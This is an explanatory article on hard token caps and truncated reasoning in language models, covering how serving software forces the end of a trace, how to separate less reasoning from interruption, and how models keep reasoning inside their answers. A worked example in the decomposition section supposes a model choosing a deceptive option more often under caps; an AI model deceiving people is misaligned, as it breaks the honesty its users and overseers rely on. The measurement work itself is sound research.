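# Hard token caps and truncated reasoning as a way to vary how long a language model thinks

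## How a token cap cuts a model's reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Many current models reply to a question by first writing a *reasoning trace*, in which they work on the problem, and then an answer. A *token cap* is a fixed limit on how much the model may write, either on the reasoning alone or on the reasoning and answer together. Companies that run models use caps to limit cost and delay. Researchers use them in experiments, keeping the question and the model the same while capping the reasoning at, for example, 500 tokens, then 1,000, then 2,000, and recording what happens to accuracy, honesty or another behaviour.

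The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks the next token based on those scores. Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, describe how the trace grows until the model produces an *end-of-thinking token*, which closes the trace and opens the answer. The model then writes its answer with the question and the trace as input, until it produces another marker that ends the output. It writes the trace and the answer in the same way, and the end-of-thinking token is just another token in the sequence, so someone other than the model can insert it.

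Without a cap, a model reasons for very different lengths on different questions. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, ran seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. For one of the models, Qwen3.8 Flash, the median trace was 535 tokens on a set of medical exam questions and 7,833 on a harder, specialist medical set. A model's *natural length* on a question is the number of tokens it would reason for if nothing stopped it. Token counts are hard to compare between models because each model family splits text into tokens differently. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, advise comparing them mainly within one model. For some of their Qwen runs, Wang and colleagues counted characters instead, treating 115,200 characters as equivalent to 32,000 tokens.

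### Why researchers cut traces instead of comparing them

Sorting a model's existing traces by length and comparing their accuracy takes less compute, but it gives a misleading picture of how length affects accuracy. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that shorter traces went with higher accuracy on both datasets and for most models, even among several traces on the same question. This doesn't show that models would do better if they reasoned less, since traces are long partly because the question is hard or the attempt has already gone wrong. The share of failed steps in a trace predicted accuracy more consistently than length did.

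*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports a correlation of -0.252 between trace length and accuracy for the small model Qwen3-4B. The correlation was about zero when the comparison was limited to traces that followed the same plan and differed only in wordiness.

Setting the length externally avoids this problem because the experimenter, not the difficulty of the question, decides when the reasoning stops. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) gave six models the same 100 programming tasks and changed only the number of reasoning steps allowed. It raised the limit where a model had failed, to see if more steps would help it succeed, and lowered the limit where a model had succeeded, to find the point at which it began to fail.

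### Four ways to make the cut

In a hypothetical example, a model gets a question with two options, A and B. Without a cap, it reasons for 1,200 tokens. The text of its reasoning favors A until token 700, then shifts towards B, and the model answers B. An experimenter decides to cut the reasoning at token 500.

The simplest method is a cap on total output. The software stops the run at the limit, and if the model is still reasoning, there is no answer. Twist and colleagues gave seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 32,000 tokens for reasoning and program code together, on six sets of coding tasks. They define *overflow* as a trace that uses the whole allowance, so with a cap of B tokens, the trace has length |y_r| = B and the answer has length |y_a| = 0. For several pairings of model and task set, more than half the runs overflowed. The invented run, capped at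 500 tokens in total, returns 500 tokens of reasoning and no answer, so the experimenter has to decide how to score a missing answer.

Capping only the reasoning usually prevents a blank answer. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token, and the model then writes an answer with no restriction on its format. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) named this technique *budget forcing*.

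*ThinkBit* (2026) shows how much the two methods can differ. It tested heavily compressed versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 competition mathematics problems. With 32,000 tokens and no forced answer, one compressed version scored 39.0% and a larger rival scored 27.8%. When the researchers closed the reasoning at 16,000 tokens and made both versions answer, the scores were 41.0% and 41.4%. The first version had led because it finished more of its traces, not because it was better at the mathematics.

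On the invented question, closing the reasoning at token 500 probably makes the model answer A, since the text so far leans towards A. The model might still answer B, because it can write any amount of text before naming an option, and some models continue reasoning there.

To prevent that, an experimenter can also write the first words of the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the option of adding "Final Answer:" after the end-of-thinking token. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions. In one, the experimenters only closed the reasoning, which leaves the model room for a little more working. In the other, they also opened the required answer format, such as the box around a final result in mathematics or the marks that begin a block of code. For two of their seven models, Wang and colleagues closed the trace, wrote "Answer:",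 allowed four more tokens and took the first option letter that appeared, which would be A in the invented run.

In the remaining method, the experimenter lets the model finish its run, cuts the saved trace at a chosen point, and asks for an answer based on the *prefix*, the part before the cut. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a chat model prompted to reason. They collected 100 traces for each question on eight multiple-choice tasks, with an average of four sentences per trace. They cut each trace after every sentence, and once before the first, and at each cut asked the model for "the single, most likely answer".

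For their other five models, Wang and colleagues sent a new request, with reasoning switched off, that quoted the prefix and told the model that its reasoning "was cut off before you finished". This works on any model whose trace the experimenter can read. Ending a trace from inside takes more access, and Wu and colleagues could not do it with closed models, whose providers do not let outsiders intervene mid-reasoning.

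For the invented question, cutting a recorded trace gives answer A from the 500-token prefix and answer B from the full run. A live cap gives only one answer, because the model never generates the last 700 tokens. Valluri and colleagues get both a capped and a full answer from a single run. When the reasoning reaches a set point, their server copies the request. The copy receives an end-of-thinking token and drafts an answer while the original continues reasoning. They did this for speed, but an experimenter could use the same method.

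Cutting a saved trace and cutting a live run should otherwise give the same result, as long as the model isn't warned about the cap. The first 500 tokens of a run don't depend on a cap the model doesn't know about, so closing a saved trace at token 500 is equivalent to closing a live one there. Wu and colleagues, however, told their models in advance that the user might interrupt and ask for a solution, which could in principle change how a model reasons from the first token.

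### What serving software does at the cap

Most researchers rely on serving software, the programs that run a model and return its output, to cut the reasoning. One widely used program is vLLM. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, the server counts tokens from the marker that opens the trace and forces the closing marker when the count reaches `thinking_token_budget`. A separate setting, `max_tokens`, limits the whole output, so both limits can apply to the same run.

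Software can force a model to stop reasoning by changing its next-token scores (logits). NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes the general tool, a *logits processor*, which changes these scores at every step before the software picks a token. vLLM's source code uses the same idea. At the limit, it masks the scores and raises the score of the marker that closes the reasoning block, so that the marker comes next however low the model had scored it. If the model then opens a new reasoning block, the code closes that one too.

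Programs differ in what they do around the marker:

| Software | At the limit |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Forces the closing marker; the operator can put a sentence of their choice in front of it |
| FastDeploy (Baidu's serving toolkit) | Forces a line break, then the closing marker; optional stop sentence |
| NVIDIA's model servers | Allow up to 10% more tokens, by default, for the current sentence to end, then force the closing marker |

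In vLLM's example, the inserted sentence is "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now." The model didn't choose those words, but they are part of its trace, and it answers as though it had written them. The optional stop sentence in FastDeploy's *thinking budget* has the same effect. The grace period in NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* can delay the cut. With a cap of 500, vLLM would cut the invented trace at token 500, perhaps in the middle of a word, while NVIDIA's software might let it run to token 550.

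NVIDIA's software also lets the operator add "Final answer:" to the closing string. That one line of configuration turns a free answer into an answer in a fixed format. Someone who reads only "a 500-token budget" in a methods section can't tell which of these things happened. (NVIDIA offers a low-effort setting as well, which encourages shorter reasoning but puts no bound on it. Methods of that kind raise different issues from a hard cap.)

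### A fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the trace

A live cap falls at a fixed count, here 500 tokens for every question. With recorded traces, researchers often cut at a fixed fraction instead. Wu and colleagues obtained the full trace, of length T, and then kept the first ⌊XT⌋ tokens, where X ran from 0.1 to 0.9. Researchers can't make this cut during the run, because T is unknown until the model has finished. On the invented trace, a 50% cut falls at token 600, before the turn, and a 60% cut falls at token 720, just after it.

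A fixed count leaves short traces alone. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gives the share it does catch a name, the *truncation rate*. If L is the natural length and b the cap, the truncation rate is

ρ(b) = Pr(L > b),

the probability that a question drawn from the benchmark has a natural length above the cap. (L here counts the whole output, answer included, since the study concerns caps on total output.)

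How often a cap cuts off reasoning depends heavily on the model and the questions. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 94% of the medical exam questions within 1,500 tokens, while Qwen3.8 Flash finished 15% of the specialist ones. A 1,500-token cap therefore changes almost nothing in the first case and cuts most of the reasoning traces in the second, and an average over all questions hides this difference. Wang and colleagues also compared forced answers with the choices of a separate decision model that read the same cut traces. At 1,500 tokens, the decision model was 4.1 percentage points more accurate over all questions and 8.6 points more accurate on the questions that the cap had cut.

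The runs that a fixed cap cuts off are also not a random sample. *The Coupling Tax* reports results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, under a cap of 512 tokens. Runs that finished within the cap were right 99.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for runs that hit it. Part of that gap must come from the cut, but part presumably comes from the questions, since those with long traces tend to be harder. Comparing cut runs with uncut runs therefore confuses length with difficulty, which caps were meant to prevent. It is safer to compare each question under the cap with the same question without it.

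Cutting each trace at a fixed fraction of its length stops every trace at a comparable stage. Wu and colleagues preferred this method for that reason, and checked their results by regrouping the runs on one mathematics competition by absolute length. For three of the models, cuts made almost no difference on the questions with the shortest traces and a clear difference in the middle range. On the longest traces, accuracy was low even without a cut, so cuts could not lower it much.

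The drawback of using a fraction is that its length in tokens varies. Thirty per cent of Qwen3.8 Flash's median trace is about 160 tokens on the medical exam questions and about 2,350 on the specialist set. A curve of accuracy against fraction therefore can't be used to predict accuracy under a 500-token budget. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against both fractions and token counts, and treat the fraction curves as diagnostics only.

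With either choice, a change in behaviour under a cap could come from the model reasoning less or from the interruption itself. On the invented question, the forced answer at token 500 is A. That could be because 500 tokens of reasoning lead this model to A, or because the cap stopped it partway through 1,200 tokens of reasoning, before it changed its answer. Had the same model reasoned briefly and finished by itself at token 500, it might have answered B.

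## Less reasoning and interrupted reasoning

A reasoning trace can be short because the model ended it, which is *less reasoning*, or because the experimenter cut off a trace that the model would have continued, which is *interrupted reasoning*. If both traces have 500 tokens, a graph of behaviour against trace length puts them at the same point on the length axis.

In the invented run with options A and B, the first 500 tokens contain an argument for A and very little about B. If the model had finished its reasoning in 500 tokens on its own, the trace would probably have covered both options in less detail.

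### Why a prefix differs from a short trace

The model's next-token probabilities make the difference exact. Take one question, and let p be a possible text of b reasoning tokens that doesn't contain the end-of-thinking token. Let P(p) be the probability that a run begins with p, and h(p) the probability that the model closes the trace immediately after p. Then:

- the model writes p and finishes there with probability P(p) × h(p);
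- the model writes p and would have continued, so that a cap at b interrupts it, with probability P(p) × (1 − h(p)).

The finished traces of length b and the interrupted prefixes of length b have the same mix of texts only if h(p) is the same for every p, meaning that the model is equally likely to stop no matter what it has written so far. This isn't true of a model that tends to stop once it has worked out an answer.

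Suppose that at token 500 half the runs have settled on an answer and half are in the middle of a calculation. The model ends the trace at that point with probability 0.2 in the settled runs and 0.001 in the others. Then 99.5% of the traces that finish at exactly 500 tokens are settled, compared with about 44% of the traces that a cap interrupts there. So even with the same model, question and length, interrupted traces are much more likely than finished ones to stop in the middle of a calculation.

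*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2025) makes the related point that an output altered by any form of budget forcing is not a standard sample from the model, because the procedure helps determine which outputs appear.

Cutting off the reasoning also affects the answer that follows. A model learns to write answers after traces that reached some kind of end, but a token cap may force it to answer after half a sentence. Marie (2026), in *Reasoning Budgets vs. Structured CoT*, points out that forced budgets create kinds of traces the model did not see in training, and asks whether the result could be worse than both full reasoning and no reasoning.

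### Fixed deadlines and sudden stops

Dean and Boddy (1988) studied a version of this problem in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. They describe a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so the robot sees each object only when it passes the partition, and has to classify it before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies from one object to the next.

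For such a robot they proposed *anytime algorithms*. Someone can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and get some answer, and the answers improve in a well-behaved way with time. They contrasted this with a procedure that has *one-shot improvement*. If δ is the time spent and τ the time the procedure needs, the value of its result is

value(δ) = 0 if δ < τ, and κ if δ ≥ τ,

where κ is a constant. A robot that has less time than τ carries out a default reaction instead.

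*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguished two kinds of anytime algorithm. A *contract algorithm* needs its total run time in advance, while an *interruptible algorithm* can return a solution whenever someone asks for one (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002, *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*). A contract algorithm can plan around its deadline and leave the decisive step until the end, so it may have nothing useful to return if someone stops it early.

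A contract algorithm can still be used when the deadline is unknown. The user runs it repeatedly with longer and longer time limits, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and keeps the result of the last completed run. In the worst case, the user stops just before the 8-second run ends and has waited almost 15 seconds for the result of a 4-second run. With more doublings, the worst-case ratio of total time to the length of the last completed run approaches four.

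A language model that is told "use at most 500 tokens" and can keep to that limit works like a contract algorithm, which is given its time limit before it starts. Some models are designed to come close to this. According to Marie, models in the style of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, offer low, medium and high reasoning levels, and models in the style of NVIDIA's Nemotron accept a reasoning budget in the prompt format. Cutting off a model that wasn't told the limit treats it as an interruptible algorithm, which can be stopped at any time and still give a usable answer. But nothing prompted the model to give its best guess early.

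In experiments, accuracy often rises smoothly as the cut moves later, which may look like evidence that the model is interruptible. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-14B's reasoning traces on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after 10% to 60% of their length. Output length and accuracy both rose steadily with later cuts. They concluded that cutting is a "reliable and interpretable way to modulate the model's effective reasoning capacity".

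The rising curve doesn't establish that, because a smooth average can hide sudden steps. Suppose that ten questions need 200, 400, 600 and so on up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and that the model has no basis for an answer before that point. A cut at 1,000 tokens gives five right answers, a cut at 1,500 gives seven and a cut at 2,000 gives ten. The curve rises steadily even though each trace improves in a single step. At the 1,000-token cut, the forced answers to the other five questions are guesses from unfinished work.

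### Four assumptions behind the simple reading

The simple reading of a capped experiment is that the model reasoned for 500 tokens where it would have used 1,200, so the missing 700 tokens explain any change in its behaviour. This needs four assumptions:

1. **The prefix resembles a finished short trace.** The first 500 tokens are roughly what the model would have written if it had been going to stop there.
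2. **Reasoning ends at the cut.** The model doesn't continue working on the question inside its answer.
3. **Every run gives an answer.** If some runs return nothing, the score depends on how the experimenter counts them.
4. **Extraction reads the answer without changing it.** Forcing an answer format or searching the output for an option letter records what the model would have answered anyway.

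If the second assumption fails, the model has reasoned for longer than the cap suggests. Failures of the third and fourth add measurement error. The first assumption can fail even in an experiment with no technical faults, where every trace closes exactly at the limit and every answer is easy to read. Such an experiment measures the effect of interrupting a model at 500 tokens, which may differ from the effect of 500 tokens of reasoning.

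### Splitting the effect in two

Testing the first assumption takes a third condition besides the full run and the cut run: a short trace that the model finished itself. Suppose that researchers measure how often a model picks a deceptive option. The behaviour rate is 10% with no cap, 16% when they tell the model to reason briefly, and 30% when they cut its normal reasoning at the same length. The total change is 20 points, and it splits as

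(30 − 10) = (16 − 10) + (30 − 16).

Of the 20-point increase in the deception rate, six points come from less reasoning and fourteen from interruption. Without the middle condition, in which the model reasoned briefly and finished, the results would have suggested that a short trace triples the rate of deception. In that condition, the rate was only 1.6 times the baseline.

The effects of shorter reasoning and interruption can also cancel out. If the rate were 10% with uncapped reasoning, 4% with brief reasoning and 10% with interrupted reasoning, a capped experiment would show no change, and researchers might conclude that the length of the reasoning doesn't matter. But brief reasoning would have lowered the rate by six points, and interruption would have raised it by six.

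Separating the effect of less reasoning from the effect of interruption takes more runs than detecting the total effect. With 200 runs per condition in the first example, the 95% confidence interval is about −1 to 13 points for the six-point part due to less reasoning, and about 6 to 22 points for the fourteen-point part due to interruption. The first interval includes zero, so a study can find the total effect without being large enough to show that less reasoning contributed to it.

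Statisticians have studied a general form of this problem. VanderWeele and Hernan (2013), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, note that Donald Rubin's standard framework for causal effects assumes that a treatment has only one version, and they extend the framework to treatments with several.

*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses breastfeeding to explain what goes wrong when versions of a treatment differ. Some mothers who start breastfeeding continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some add formula. Making mothers start may lead to different durations and types of breastfeeding than when mothers choose to start, and so to a different infant weight at three months. This could violate *causal consistency*, the assumption that if a person received treatment level a, the observed outcome equals the outcome that would have followed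 from setting the treatment to a.

A reasoning trace can be 500 tokens long because the model ended it there unprompted, because the model was following an instruction, or because a longer trace was cut off. Cuts also differ, since some software adds a stop sentence before the closing marker and some doesn't. If these versions of the treatment produce different behaviour rates, 500 tokens of reasoning has no single effect. Describing the treatment more precisely solves part of the problem. "The effect of closing the trace at token 500, with no warning and a free answer" has a definite value that another laboratory can try to reproduce.

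The total effect of 20 points is enough for, for example, a company that plans to run a model with a hard cap, because it only needs to know how the model behaves under that cap. The split matters to someone who wants to learn what the reasoning does, or to predict how a model behaves when it reasons briefly without a cap.

### The trouble with every comparator

The split between the effects of less reasoning and interrupted reasoning is only as reliable as its middle condition, the *comparator*, which is a short finished trace. Every way of getting such a trace changes something besides its length.

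An instruction is the easiest method, but it adds text to the prompt, and the model may respond to more than the request about length. It might take "Answer quickly" to mean that the question is unimportant, or cut its checks before anything else. In a test of deception, that could change how often the model deceives even if the trace stayed the same length. Studies of honesty that ask for a set number of sentences have the same problem. In the notation above, an instruction changes P(p), the probability of every possible text, from the first token.

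Models may also fail to follow the instruction. Muennighoff and colleagues compared ways of controlling length on a model they had trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Thinking Experimental. A prompt that asked for short thinking produced longer traces. They also tried stating a token limit in the prompt on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model scored 26.7% when they did not enforce the limit and 3.3% when they cut the reasoning off there.

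Cutting the traces at 1,024 tokens greatly lowered the score, but the experiment can't show how much of the 23-point gap came from interruption and how much from less reasoning, because the uncut traces could run past 1,024 tokens. The sample was also small, with eight right answers out of 30 without the cut and one out of 30 with it.

In their main comparison of methods on AIME24, budget forcing reached 56.7% at its best setting, while token instructions and a third method, resampling, each reached 40.0% at theirs. Budget forcing can lengthen reasoning as well as cut it, by replacing the end-of-thinking token with "Wait", so its best score may not come from a cut. The comparison measures how well each method turns extra computing into accuracy, which makes it less relevant here than it looks. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, by Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, tests budget forcing across several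 model families and reports that it helps in some cases but not others.

In resampling, the experimenter runs the model on the same question until a trace happens to finish within the limit, and keeps that trace. This seems like a good way to get less reasoning because the prompt doesn't change, the model ends the trace itself, and every question stays in the sample, so easy questions can't dominate the short group.

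When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled until a trace fit within a token limit, accuracy fell rather than rose as they raised the limit. They suggest that short traces tend to be ones where the model was on the right track from the start, while long traces often contain mistakes and backtracking, so resampling under a tight limit favors attempts that happened to start well.

This agrees with the definition of h(p). The model is more likely to stop when the work has gone well, so keeping only the traces that stopped early selects for those that went well. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found that shorter traces were more accurate even among attempts at the same question, which probably has the same cause.

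Using lucky traces as the comparator for accuracy makes brief reasoning look better than it is, which understates the loss from less reasoning and overstates the loss from interruption. An instruction to reason briefly has the same bias if the model partly ignores it, because the supposedly brief traces contain extra reasoning. The true split between the two losses may therefore lie outside the range given by the two comparators. For behaviours such as deception, even the direction of the bias is hard to guess, because nobody knows in advance whether a lucky trace is more honest.

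Another approach is to restrict the trace's format. Marie describes software that allows only text that fits a *grammar*, a set of rules that may, for example, limit the trace to a few labelled lines. The model has to compress its reasoning to fit, so the trace is short and complete. Marie's objection to forced budgets applies here too, because the model's training didn't include traces in this format.

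Models with trained effort levels avoid most of these faults because the limit is part of the input from the start and the model has been trained to meet it. But training can change more than length, so a model's low and high settings may also differ in tone or caution. If the model offers only three levels, an experimenter also can't set the length freely.

### Comparing cuts with medium-length reasoning

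*Mid-Think* tests the first assumption most directly. Yang and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3 models, which have one mode with reasoning and one without. To find out what switches between the modes, they measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it writes a new one. Later tokens gave the most weight to the word "Okay" at the start of the trace when the model reasoned, and to the blank line after the closed, empty trace when it didn't.

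Mid-Think puts both cues in the prompt. It opens and closes an empty reasoning block, adds a blank line, then opens a second block under a different label that begins with "Okay". The model reasons for a medium length and stops on its own, so this counts as less reasoning in the sense defined above.

On MATH500, Qwen3-14B scored 94.4% with full reasoning and an average output of 4,904 tokens. The researchers also capped the reasoning at several lengths and, separately, tried a prompt that encouraged shorter output. Two pairs of conditions have similar average lengths:

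| Finished short reasoning | Cut reasoning | Loss from less reasoning | Further loss from interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Think: 92.1%, 2,589 tokens | 2,000-token cap: 89.6%, 2,673 tokens | 2.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Prompt to be brief: 91.2%, 3,131 tokens | 3,000-token cap: 91.2%, 3,315 tokens | 3.2 points | 0 points |

The first pair suggests that interruption accounts for half the loss, and the second that it accounts for none. Both could be true, since the cuts differ in length and interruption could do more damage when it comes earlier. But the differences are small, and with 500 questions, chance alone moves each score by a point or so. The model scored slightly lower with the 4,000-token cap (90.8%) than with the 3,000-token cap (91.2%), which is probably noise. I read the table as showing a loss from interruption of between zero and a few points, for this model on this kind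 of problem.

The averages also don't show how each method distributes tokens across questions. Suppose an easy question has a natural length of 1,000 tokens and a hard one 5,000. A 2,000-token cap gives them 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, while halving every trace gives them 500 and 2,500. Both methods average 1,500 tokens, but halving gives the hard question 500 more. Yang and colleagues similarly criticize fixed caps for not accounting for the difficulty of each question. Part of Mid-Think's advantage over the 2,000-token cap may therefore come from better allocation, and the interruption itself may lower the score by less than 2.5 points.

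An experimenter can remove this difference by matching lengths question by question. The model first produces its brief trace for a question, and the experimenter then cuts the long trace for that question to the same number of tokens. This does not fix the comparator's other faults.

Cutting each trace at a fraction of its length also gives each problem tokens in proportion to its natural length. Yang and colleagues compared Mid-Think with such cuts on Qwen3 models of three sizes, and its accuracy was close to that of a cut at about half the trace. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mid-Think did better than cuts that used a similar number of tokens. The first assumption seems roughly right for these models on mathematics problems and weaker on the science questions. If the models continued reasoning in their answers after the cut, though, the assumption may look more accurate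 than it is.

Mid-Think is also an imperfect comparison, because its cue has to match the model's training. Replacing "Okay" with "We" on Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 92.3% to 82.2%, about the same as the model's accuracy with no reasoning. Mid-Think also gives only one medium length per model and question, so a researcher can't use it to get a trace of exactly 500 tokens.

Less reasoning can lower accuracy even when nothing interrupts it. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B solved 65.9% with full reasoning and 49.7% with Mid-Think, which cut its average output from 9,931 tokens to 2,212. A similar drop under a cap of about that length would not, by itself, show that the interruption caused it.

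## Whether the reasoning stops at the cap

A model can keep working on the question after a hard cap cuts off its thinking, although the simple reading of a capped experiment assumes that it stops there. Serving software can force the end-of-thinking token, but it doesn't control what the model writes next. If the answer has no fixed format, the model can spend the first few hundred or few thousand tokens of it on more reasoning. This continued reasoning inside the answer is called *reasoning leakage*.

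In the invented run, the cap closes the reasoning at token 500, but the model might use another 500 tokens of its answer to check option B before answering B. The experimenter would record 500 tokens of reasoning, although the model had reasoned for about 1,000.

### How answers grow after a cut

Wu and colleagues measured leakage across five families of open-weight models. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B at its high effort setting, and Magistral-Small-1.2. They repeated the work on GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron-3-Nano, and two Llama models (8B and 70B) that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and LiveCodeBench. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and at each point tried both of their hard stops, one that only closed the trace and one that also opened the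 answer format.

Accuracy mostly rose as the cut moved later. The exception was Magistral, which did slightly better on the coding tasks with a late cut than with no cut.

They also counted the tokens each model wrote after the cut. On the harder tasks, AIME and LiveCodeBench, early cuts often led to longer answers, sometimes ten times as long as those after full reasoning. Larger models seemed to leak less. GPT-OSS-120B leaked less than GPT-OSS-20B, and the 70B Llama model leaked less than the 8B one.

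Opening the answer format shortened the answers in mathematics and also lowered accuracy. It had little effect in coding, because the models reasoned in the program's comments. In one example, the model had to decide, for each road on a map, whether closing it would change the shortest route. It wrote a few dozen lines of working code and then a very long run of comments in which it proposed a rule, tested it on the sample input, found that it failed and tried another. One comment reads "So I'm stuck again." These comments are reasoning, but they would be counted as answer tokens because they are inside a code block.

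The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, continued reasoning in a different place, after it had already given an answer in the required box. Asked how old Caroline is if she is three times older than Ben, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Chris is 4, the model boxed 12, worked through the problem step by step, and boxed 24. Only the first box shows what the model could answer from the prefix, because the second came after more reasoning.

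Cutting mid-sentence doesn't seem to cause the leakage, since Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern on the mathematics tasks when Wu and colleagues moved the cuts to the ends of paragraphs. Terse reasoning doesn't prevent it either. When they prompted Qwen3-8B to use Chain of Draft, which has the model write each step in a few words, and cut the traces at 30%, its answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench.

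There is less evidence about closed models. Wu and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and asked it to write its thinking and its answer in two labelled fields, so that they could cut the thinking. Leakage appeared there too, but in this set-up the model performed far below its usual level, and its built-in reasoning may respond differently to a cut.

### Why plots of accuracy against thinking tokens mislead

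Developers often plot a model's accuracy against its thinking budget to show how well it performs under a cap. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes such a plot for the largest Qwen3 model on four benchmarks and describes the improvement with budget as smooth. Wu and colleagues object that these plots treat the length of the answer as constant and negligible.

The error is largest at the left of the plot, because the most reasoning leaks into the answer after the earliest cuts. Suppose that a model normally writes a 500-token answer, and that a cap of 8,000 tokens leaves that answer unchanged while a cap of 1,000 makes it ten times as long. The plot puts the second condition at 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model wrote about 4,500 tokens of extra working in its answer, so the point belongs at about 5,500. The plot therefore makes the model look as if it does well with very little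 reasoning.

The same applies to experiments that cap the reasoning and leave a large allowance for the answer. Twist and colleagues kept the total at 32,000 tokens and closed the reasoning trace at limits from 0 to 28,000, in steps of 4,000. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and a Llama model trained on R1's outputs all did better at some limits than with no limit. With a limit of 4,000, though, a model still had 28,000 tokens for its program and any comments. A good score at that limit is useful to someone who wants working code, but it doesn't show that 4,000 tokens of reasoning were enough.

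### Asking the model to hurry

An experimenter can ask the model to finish soon instead of closing the trace. The model then ends its own trace, so this looks like a way to shorten the reasoning without interrupting it. Wu and colleagues tried this at the same five points by adding a first-person passage to the unfinished trace, to the effect that the user had asked for an answer as soon as possible and that the model would finish promptly.

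Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less after the request, while Magistral's output length changed little. When the request came at 90% of the trace, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they discussed the request. Accuracy stayed close to that of full reasoning on the easy tasks but fell by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

Much of the fall came from runs that ended almost at once. Wu and colleagues call this *panic*, and count a run as panic if the model closes its trace after using less than 1% of the context it has left (the amount of text it can still handle). For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME, the rate depended on when the request came:

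| Request at | Runs that quit almost at once |
|---|---|
| 10% of the trace | 27.2% |
| 30% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 18.8% |
| 70% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 4.6% |

The 1% threshold is loose, since a model with 100,000 tokens left could reason for several hundred more and still count as quitting. But halving the threshold only lowered the rate at the 30% point from 30.5% to 30.0%, so most of these runs must have stopped well before reaching the threshold. On LiveCodeBench the rates were between 5% and 8%. GPT-OSS-120B quit in 52.8% of runs, compared with 30.7% for the 20B model, although it leaked less after hard stops. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to quitting, but they give "up to 80%" of the loss in one place and over 90% of the new errors in another.

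In their example, GPT-OSS had to find the chance that a lottery player wins the grand prize, given that she wins some prize. Before the request, the model had worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. After the request, it wrote one more sentence and ended the trace. In its answer it found the 115 again, divided 1/210 by 115/210, and wrote 1/105 instead of 1/115. The reasoning was almost complete, and the model would probably have caught the copying error in a longer trace.

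When asked to hurry, a model sometimes compresses the rest of its reasoning and finishes, and sometimes stops almost where a hard cut would have stopped it. An average over both kinds of run doesn't measure brief reasoning, so experimenters should at least report how often the model stopped at once.

### A second end-of-thinking token

Answer length is an indirect sign of leakage, because an answer can also be long for other reasons. A more direct sign is that some models continue to reason after the software inserts an end-of-thinking token, and then write another one themselves.

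Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied these repeated tokens in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (‹/think› is the end-of-thinking token). They ran four open-weight models on 2,087 questions from GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. Two of them, R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-14B, are Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. The others are Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from the makers of Qwen3.

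They used two published methods that stop a model when it seems to have an answer, rather than at a fixed point. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait", and stops the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer is above 95%. DynaSoR prompts for a trial answer every 256 tokens and stops when three in a row agree. Both methods should be gentler than an arbitrary cap, since they interrupt the model only after it has settled on an answer.

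The measure is the *regeneration rate*, the share of all runs in which the model writes another end-of-thinking token in its answer:

regeneration rate = (runs with a second token ÷ all runs) × 100%.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, it was:

| Model | Stopped by DEER | Stopped by DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
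| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, because two 14B models differ widely. Koh and colleagues suggest that how a developer trained the model may also matter.

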